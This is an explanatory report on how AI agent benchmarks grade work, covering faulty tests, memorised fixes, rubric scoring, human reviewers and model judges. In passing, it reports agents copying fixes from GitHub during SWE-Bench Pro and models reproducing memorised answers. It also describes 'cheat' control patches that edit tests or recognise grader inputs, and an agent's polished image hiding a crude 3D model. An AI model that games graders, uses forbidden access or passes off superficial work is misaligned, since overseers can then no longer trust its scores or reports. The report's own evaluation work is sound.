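In tests of seven language models with four reasoning strategies, agents tended to stay within numerical limits, such as the budget, as users added preferences, but satisfied the preferences less well. More elaborate strategies didn't consistently help.

A simulation can measure how a plan would unfold, but someone still has to decide what makes a trip good. For example, an afternoon in a café lowers the share of time spent at attractions, but the traveller may enjoy the trip more.

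### Live search instead of fixed records

Choi and colleagues also tested ATLAS outside TravelPlanner's fixed records. They replaced its search tools with Google Search and moved the trip dates to August and September 2025. After each plan, they told the agent which constraints it had broken and let it try again. ATLAS's final pass rate rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after three turns. ReAct reached 58.9%, and a single agent without ATLAS's division of labour reached 27.2%.

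The 83.9% measures how well ATLAS repairs a plan after someone has pointed out the faults, but a real traveller might not notice that a hotel has a minimum stay. The 26.1% is a better measure of how well ATLAS plans unaided, and it is well below the 44.4% that ATLAS scored with fixed records.

The systems performed more similarly on their first attempts than they had with the fixed records. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of options online, which makes it easier to find a valid plan without an advanced search. That may explain the smaller gap between systems, but it can't explain why ATLAS did worse on its first attempt online.

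Live search also changes the grading, because no fixed database lists every real hotel and its current price. Instead, a model judge with its own search tool checked the facts. It judged more than 92% of ATLAS's final plans to be free of invented or incorrect information, compared with 76% of ReAct's. No one can repeat the test exactly, because prices and availability have since changed.

### What travel agents do that a list can't

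Somebody has to know what the traveller wants before they can write a list of constraints. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers about how they find this out. The travellers also tried Gemini and Tripadvisor in summer 2024, so their complaints about those tools may be out of date. The sample is small, but the interviews are still useful evidence of how people plan.

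Some tests have a simulated user reveal preferences gradually, but those preferences exist from the start. Real travellers often form theirs while planning. One decided she wanted to see autumn leaves in Japan only after seeing a photograph of red maples. Another, looking for a child-friendly restaurant, ruled one out when a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever been to.

Human travel agents ask about past trips as well as the next one. When clients described a memorable meal in Paris, one agent concluded that food mattered to them. Another, hearing that a client likes hiking, asks whether that means paved paths or dirt trails in the mountains. Travel agents also challenge requests that can't work, such as a four-day holiday in the Maldives for someone who would need days just to get there. In TREK, the right response to an impossible request is to refuse and name the cause, but a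 travel agent would also suggest an alternative.

Preferences can also conflict, and marking each constraint pass or fail doesn't show which preferences the traveller would give up. Travellers usually schedule the activity they care about most and fit the rest around it. Travel agents book early when options are scarce or prices are rising, even if the rest of the itinerary is undecided. TravelPlanner gives a repeated restaurant the same weight as a nonexistent flight, since either fails the plan.

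Even the commonsense rules don't suit everyone, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently. One traveller in the interviews objected to an itinerary with four museums in three days, though it would satisfy the rule against repeating an attraction if the museums were different. Another leaves restaurants undecided because she once met long queues and now prefers to choose on the spot. A grader that requires a complete itinerary might fail the plan she wants.

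## Judging a code change by running tests

A grader can run a repaired program to check what it does, which isn't possible with an itinerary. SWE-bench and its successors grade an agent's repair mainly with tests that the project's own programmers wrote, so nobody has to draw up a list of constraints for each task. But the programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can be unreliable for grading any other.

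### From a resolved issue to a task

When programmers on GitHub fix a reported bug, they usually submit the fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge into the code. Many pull requests also add tests for the bug. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and discarded any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

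Given the issue and the old code, the agent produces a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass once the programmers' fix is in place. They check that the bug is gone.
- *Regression tests* pass both before and after the fix. They check that nothing else broke.

A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test in both groups. The agent isn't told which tests the harness will run, and its copy of the code doesn't include the ones written for the fix.

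In the earlier example of an importer that crashes on an empty date, a fail-to-pass test might import a file with an empty date and check that the program skips the record. The regression tests would include the billing tests. The agent's first edit would fail because it stopped the crash but broke the billing code. Its second edit would pass. An agent that did nothing would fail every SWE-bench task, because each has at least one fail-to-pass test.

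The tests check new behaviour much less than existing behaviour. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, while the median task has 51 regression tests.

### A patch or a whole machine

Terminal-Bench grades the state of the whole machine the agent worked on, whereas SWE-bench grades only the patch. Its 89 tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each task as an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. When the agent finishes, the tests check what the task should have produced, such as a file, a setting or a working program. The agent can reach the required state by any route, as it can when the test checks a booking database.

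The state of a machine can also depend on things that neither the agent nor the test's author controls. Terminal-Bench's release notes for version 2.1 (2026) report faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on something from the internet that had since changed. Eight didn't allow enough computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. One task required a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

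Fixing these faults raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1 points, the largest gain of any agent. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. The faults had made agents look weaker than they were but had barely changed their order. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

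On 1 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard with 87.64%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27%, lower by about a third of one task.

### Correct repairs that fail

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tests remained after the review.

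In a task called pylint-4551, the tests can reject a working fix. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. The user's issue never mentions that name, so an agent can make the program draw correct diagrams and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

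In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the issue describes. SymPy is a mathematics library, and one of its functions finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The pull request fixed this problem and two others, and its tests check all three. Agents often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two.

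OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced details of one implementation, as in pylint-4551.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't describe, as in sympy-18199.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit provides little information about the other 362 tasks. o3 usually passed those, so their tests are less likely to be too strict, but they could be too weak.

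### Fixes that models remember

An agent can pass an unfair test if it already knows the detail the test requires. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench come from public projects, which model developers also use as training data.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

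OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, using up to 15 turns to find out what each had memorized. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced the task's description and the exact code change. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

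This experiment shows that the models had seen some of the fixes, but not that they use those memories when they repair code. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that they do, though it is a single example.

Later scores also suggest that models solve some tasks from memory. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with 95.0%. It failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have guessed some of the unstated details from the surrounding code, and o3 had occasionally solved some of these tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers considered the 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that solves most of them has probably either seen the answers or become very good at guessing what a test will check, and its SWE-bench Verified score doesn't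 show which.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both problems. To make it less likely that models had seen the fixes, they took public code only from projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups. To make the tests fairer, they gave the agent a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Such a list would have solved the problem in pylint-4551.

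The benchmark has 731 public tasks, another 276 from the startups, and 858 that Deng and colleagues keep secret. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in about two files for SWE-bench.

Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reported at launch in September 2025 that GPT-5 had the best score on the public tasks, 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%.

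Better models account for only part of this rise. In later runs on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, with up to 250 turns per task and no limit on cost, GPT-5 scored 36.3% at high reasoning effort. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% in their revised results. Changes in how the researchers ran GPT-5 therefore added 13 to 18.5 points to its score.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, and OpenAI had those reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation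 of the benchmark.

Most of the faults were familiar, such as tests that enforced details the instructions didn't mention, and instructions that left out requirements or contradicted the tests. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so agents may be worse than people at noticing weak tests. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so they would have missed faults in tasks the filter didn't flag.

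OpenAI also found some remembered fixes, but they were rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete one.

### Measuring how many tests are too strict

Expert audits are expensive. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to search for overly strict tests. Each model saw the task and its tests but not the original fix. It had to decide whether the tests would accept every reasonable correct fix written by competent developers who knew the project and had read the task but not the tests. They flagged a task only if both models decided that some such fix would fail.

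In one flagged task, a form for entering dates crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The only requirement in the issue is that the form stop crashing, but the test passes only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Earlier human reviews or agent results indicated whether each of 206 tasks was overly strict or fair. On these tasks, the two models together caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

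The gap could exist just because flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks wherever they required something the issue left open. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test will let more patches through, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. This let 29% of the failed patches pass, most of them on five tasks. Many of these patches that the researchers inspected had missed something the original test was right to check. When the model was allowed to leave fair tests unchanged, it loosened none of them.

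If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits because a loosened test may accept a wrong repair. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also edited the tests, so the regrading isn't fully independent of the original flags.

### Wrong repairs that pass

A test that checks too little can accept a wrong patch. Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The issue to be fixed was that this function couldn't handle missing values. The original test removes values from both the *x* and *y* lists, but never from just one. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passed the test, although the program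 would stop with an error on any data in which only *x* had gaps.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this case by having GPT-4o write extra tests. They ran each new test on both the reference solution and the agents' accepted patches, and two researchers examined the cases where the results differed. They found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong.

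They also found mistakes in how the harness reads test results. The harness searches the log to identify which tests passed, and it sometimes mistook a line of description for a test name. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Counting both kinds of error, they found 345 wrong patches marked as passing in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks.

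In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write tests that reach the parts of the program affected by each fix. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches that pass the original tests, and add more tests to catch any that the new tests also missed. The 30 best submissions included 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

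The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that their new tests for 53 of them were too strict because they required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20%. If they had left out the 53 tasks, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

It isn't always clear whether a stronger test is fair. In one Django task, the agent has to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't. Those patches work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password is stored as a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues count them as wrong. One could object that the issue doesn't ask for this conversion, in which case the new test has the same fault as the one in pylint-4551.

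*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks passing patches against the task's instructions. An agent reads a patch, looks for stated or clearly implied requirements that it might break, and writes a test for each one. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the instructions require what it checks. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one such test.

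The rate varied by benchmark, from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid weak ones. DeepSWE supplied most of the attempts, so it strongly influences the overall figure. Longer and more detailed instructions may explain part of the variation, since they give a patch more requirements to miss.

The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is well below the 20% in *SWE-ABS*. One reason may be that Yao, Wang and colleagues audited only patches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than the models behind the 2025 submissions. Another may be that they rejected a patch only if it broke a requirement in the instructions. It remains unclear how many accepted patches are wrong, but both studies found too many to treat a pass as proof of a correct repair. The project's maintainers might also refuse to merge a correct patch.

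The errors caused by overly strict tests and by weak tests can partly cancel out in a submission's score. Aggarwal and Hu's upper estimate is that fairer tests would add a median of 45 tasks, or 9 points, to a leading submission's score on SWE-bench Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues estimate that stronger tests would subtract an average of 14.6 points. Together, these corrections would lower the score by less than 6 points, although nearly a quarter of the grades might have been wrong. Correcting for strict tests also changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and correcting for weak tests changed the rank of all 30.

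### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks and made individual repairs to 391. The remaining 251 got only the improved grading program that every task received. They also cut agents off from the internet because some had copied fixes from GitHub.

An agent looked for faults in each task by comparing its instructions with its tests and reference solution. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 then each attempted every task in two scaffolds, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The attempts exposed 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed. Some faults show up only when the tests reject a capable agent's reasonable solution.

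In one task, an agent has to make a security scanner list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. The agents' scanners reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes ".app", a step the instructions didn't mention. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

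Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the suspect tasks. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the reference solution added, the instructions had to state that behaviour but not how to program it. The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
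| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little, or check the wrong thing | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of the broken share. The two figures measure different things. Nearly half of the 480 needed only a change to their grading files, such as running just the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests, and many of those tasks would often have been graded correctly anyway.

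The engineers checked their changes to the instructions by *blind re-implementation*. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. Dan and colleagues accepted the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

Blind re-implementation is a much better check than running the reference solution, which passes even when the instructions omit something essential. In the Mac task, an engineer working from the old instructions would probably have written "Sample.app" and failed, revealing the omission. But one success shows only that the instructions were sufficient for one engineer. Another might read them differently and write a valid solution that fails. Blind re-implementation also can't detect weak tests, since a correct solution passes those too.

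### Scores on the repaired tasks

Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks from those that at least two of five model families had failed. The table gives the scores for seven of the 11 systems they tested.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
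| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks, including one of the hard ones. The full set can no longer be used to tell the best systems apart, though it still clearly separates them from the weakest.

The systems' scores are further apart on the hard tasks, but a model whose failures helped select those tasks will look worse on them than one whose failures played no part. This might be one reason Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set but scores 29 points lower on the hard tasks.

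### How much of the failure lay in the tests

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% in September 2025 to 80.3% in May 2026. The best score on the repaired version is 99.4%. Faulty tasks explain only a minority of the failures in September 2025 but could explain most of those in May 2026.

OpenAI's two reviews found that 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks were broken. In some of these, the main fault was a weak test, which makes a task easier to pass. Excluding those, about 23% to 25% of all the tasks could fail a correct repair. GPT-5 failed 76.7% of the tasks at launch, so such faulty tasks account for at most a third of its failures. The rest came from the model or from how the researchers ran it.

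The agent that scored 80.3% failed 19.7% of the tasks, and more tasks than that have faults of this kind. The faults could therefore account for all of its failures, but they probably don't, because agents pass some faulty tasks by guessing or remembering the right detail.

More direct evidence comes from 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired. Every agent they had tried on the old versions failed 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15. The agents that failed the old versions used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which were also tested on the new ones, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Another repair fixed the grading program, which couldn't run the hidden tests on correct patches that also edited a sample file the tests needed to change. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had lost credit for a total of 44 runs because of this problem.

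Discarding tasks also raised the scores. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. If it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, it would have solved 87.3% of the original 731, so discarding them added at most about 12 points. The remaining 7 points, from 80.3% to 87.3%, must come from the other repairs, better models or different settings.

The models did improve. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks stayed the same, the best score rose from 55.0% in December 2024 to 78.8% a year later and 95.0% in June 2026. Remembered fixes may explain some of this rise, but probably not all of it. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where every system faces the same repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5's solve rate on the hard tasks is 45 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 5.5's.

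Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 99.4% of the tasks, but the share it repaired correctly is probably lower. Overly strict tests can have rejected correct repairs on at most 0.6% of the tasks, so any substantial error left in the score must come from wrong repairs that passed. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but they wrote almost no new tests for the tasks they kept. Yao, Wang and colleagues had found that 29.2% of the passing patches they checked on the original version of the benchmark broke a requirement. That rate doesn't apply directly to Claude Opus 5, because it comes from a different model and includes tasks that are no longer in the benchmark.

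## Judging open-ended work with rubrics and human reviewers

A project's maintainers may not want a repair even if it fixes the bug and passes every test. Suppose an agent fixed the importer by copying the same date check into five files, although the project already had a function for it. The program would work, but the next programmer to change the rule would have to find all five copies. Running the program doesn't reveal the duplication, and a test can't measure whether a report is clear or whether an itinerary suits the family that will follow it. To judge these qualities, test authors rely on people, or on written criteria that a person or a language model applies.

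### Patches that maintainers would turn down

Maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection, such as poor code quality, damage to other code or failure to fix the problem.

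METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. It counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without it, their acceptance rates were between a third and a half of their test scores. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, but others didn't fix the reported bug or broke other code. The reviews also showed progress that the tests had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of issues as the older Claude Opus 4, but wrote better code.

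The 68% shows how much acceptance depends on who reviews a patch and when. Dividing by it is a fair correction only if maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, and the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

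The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

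*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that test results predicted which GitHub pull requests maintainers merged with an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But test results were available for only 3.7% of the requests. Many programmers also fix failing tests before asking for a review, so one would expect passing tests to be a weak predictor of which requests get merged.

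### How a rubric is built and scored

A rubric breaks the task of judging a piece of work into smaller questions. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes it as a list of criteria, a weight for each, and a rule for combining the results into a score. Whoever writes the criteria for a code change should study the repository first, because the bug report may not mention the project's conventions.

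Different kinds of criteria need different scoring rules. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of software documentation, has requirements that always apply and conditional criteria that count only when relevant. It also has guardrails, which deduct points for faults such as an invented command but give no credit for avoiding them. If avoiding faults earned credit, an agent that wrote nothing could still score points.

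A weighted average can hide a serious fault. Suppose a grader applies this rubric to the agent's first repair of the importer, which stopped the crash but broke the billing code.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The importer skips records with an empty date | 0.40 | Yes |
| The log lists each skipped record | 0.20 | Yes |
| Billing still rejects invoices with no date | 0.15 | No |
| The code is readable and follows the project's style | 0.15 | Yes |
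| The description explains the change | 0.10 | Yes |

The repair scores 0.85. If the threshold for passing is 0.80, it passes, and the company starts processing invoices it should have stopped. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would reject this repair, but it would also reject one whose only fault was awkward style, because style has the same weight as billing.

A must-pass condition solves this problem. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use two kinds. A *blocker* is a criterion that limits the score if the agent fails it, and a *gate* is a condition that reduces the score to zero. If *w* is a criterion's weight, *c* is the agent's score on it between 0 and 1, and *k* is the limit for that task, then:

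- score = 0, if any gate fails
- score = min(Σ*wc*, *k*), if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- score = Σ*wc*, otherwise

If the billing criterion were a blocker with a limit of 0.60, the repair would score 0.60 instead of 0.85 and fail. If the criterion were a gate, the repair would score 0.

Too many must-pass conditions would make grading all-or-nothing, as in TravelPlanner, where an entire trip plan fails if it repeats a restaurant. DoGBench reserves its highest priority for defects that would block a change by themselves, such as unsafe instructions or a seriously wrong description of the product, and excludes matters of style.

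Gates can also put the checks in a sensible order. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write small web applications and apply the rubric only to those that run. An application with invalid code scores 0, one that fails when run scores 0.1, and one that runs scores above 0.2, by an amount that depends on how well it meets the criteria.

The pass threshold affects the results as much as the weights do. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed at 60%, whichever criteria the agent misses. An employer might require much more. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65% on rubrics for tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer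 ones, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Change requests written by engineers

ExpertCrowd-SWE consists of 100 change requests that practising engineers wrote for projects they knew well. Vrdoljak and colleagues, who work for the freelancing company Toptal, wanted the grades to reflect whether a maintainer would merge the change. The median request is 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers couldn't use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, so models are less likely to have memorised the answer.

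The median grader has ten weighted criteria. Most are scripts that use the program through its public interface, for example by adding a job to a queue and checking that it runs. Because these scripts avoid checking the code's internal details, they shouldn't reject a good change over an unexpected function name, as the tests for pylint-4551 did.

Before a task can be used, its grader has to give the reference solution full marks and give zero to both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. Many tasks also have *control patches*, changes of known quality that the grader must classify correctly:

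- 35 tasks include a valid alternative solution, which must pass.
- 30 include a cheat, such as a patch that edits the tests or recognises the grader's inputs, which must fail.
- 42 include a lazy or empty attempt, which must score low.

But 65 of the tasks have no valid alternative, so their graders could still be too strict.

Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026. The last column shows how many points each model lost to blockers and gates.

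| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned about two thirds of the available credit but finished only about a quarter of its runs with full marks. Partial credit is most useful for comparing the weaker models. Pass-or-fail grading would have put the bottom four between 1% and 4%, hiding Gemini 3.8 Flash's clear lead over the other three. All the scores are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found difficult.

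Blockers reduced the score in 7.8% of runs and gates in 2.3%. They didn't change the ranking, but they greatly affected scores on some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs of a task about how Asynq, a background job system, handles cancelled jobs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is small enough to be due to chance, and it also depends on how one counts unfinished work. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. A user would probably count those runs as failures. If all 27 had scored zero, Claude Opus 5.5's average would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's, although the unfinished work might have earned some credit.

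The benchmark gives little weight to readability and style. A language model judges at least one criterion in only ten tasks, and these criteria carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept this share small because model judges can be biased and unreliable. As a result, the grades are easy to reproduce but provide little information about many of the code-quality problems that led METR's maintainers to reject patches.

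### Professionals as graders

In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They can weigh everything they notice, including faults nobody thought to put in a rubric. But a preference for one piece of work doesn't show whether the other was good enough to use.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses human reviewers to judge agents' work on 240 projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Three reviewers compare each piece of the agent's work with what the professional delivered, and the majority decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good.

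Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among reviewers, but raw agreement can be high when nearly all the work is bad. The best agent passed only 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95.1% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence that reviewers agree about which work is acceptable.

The best score has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, roughly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. On the latest Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 21.25%, or 51 of 240 projects. GPT-6 Astra is one project behind, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 17.92%.

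The rise is due to changes in the test setup as well as better models. Early agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client might, so that the first could revise it.

Some agents' work looks better than it is. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the model in suitable software.

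### How well model judges agree with people

Test authors usually measure how well a model judge agrees with people by calculating Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports human verdicts on agents' work in 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Two practising bankers independently decided whether the work met each of 2,464 criteria, and they agreed on 92.1%. About 66.3% of the criteria were met. If each banker had marked that share as met at random, they would have agreed 55.3% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.82.

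A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. Dücker and colleagues, who designed Gandalf, compared the verdicts of four model judges with these final ones. They also tested the judges on 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar or sending messages.

| Judge | What it examines | Errors on banking | Errors on personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
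| Gandalf | The agent's files and tools, in any order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Changes to the files, converted to text | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The transcript | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a set procedure | 18.5% | 19.8% |

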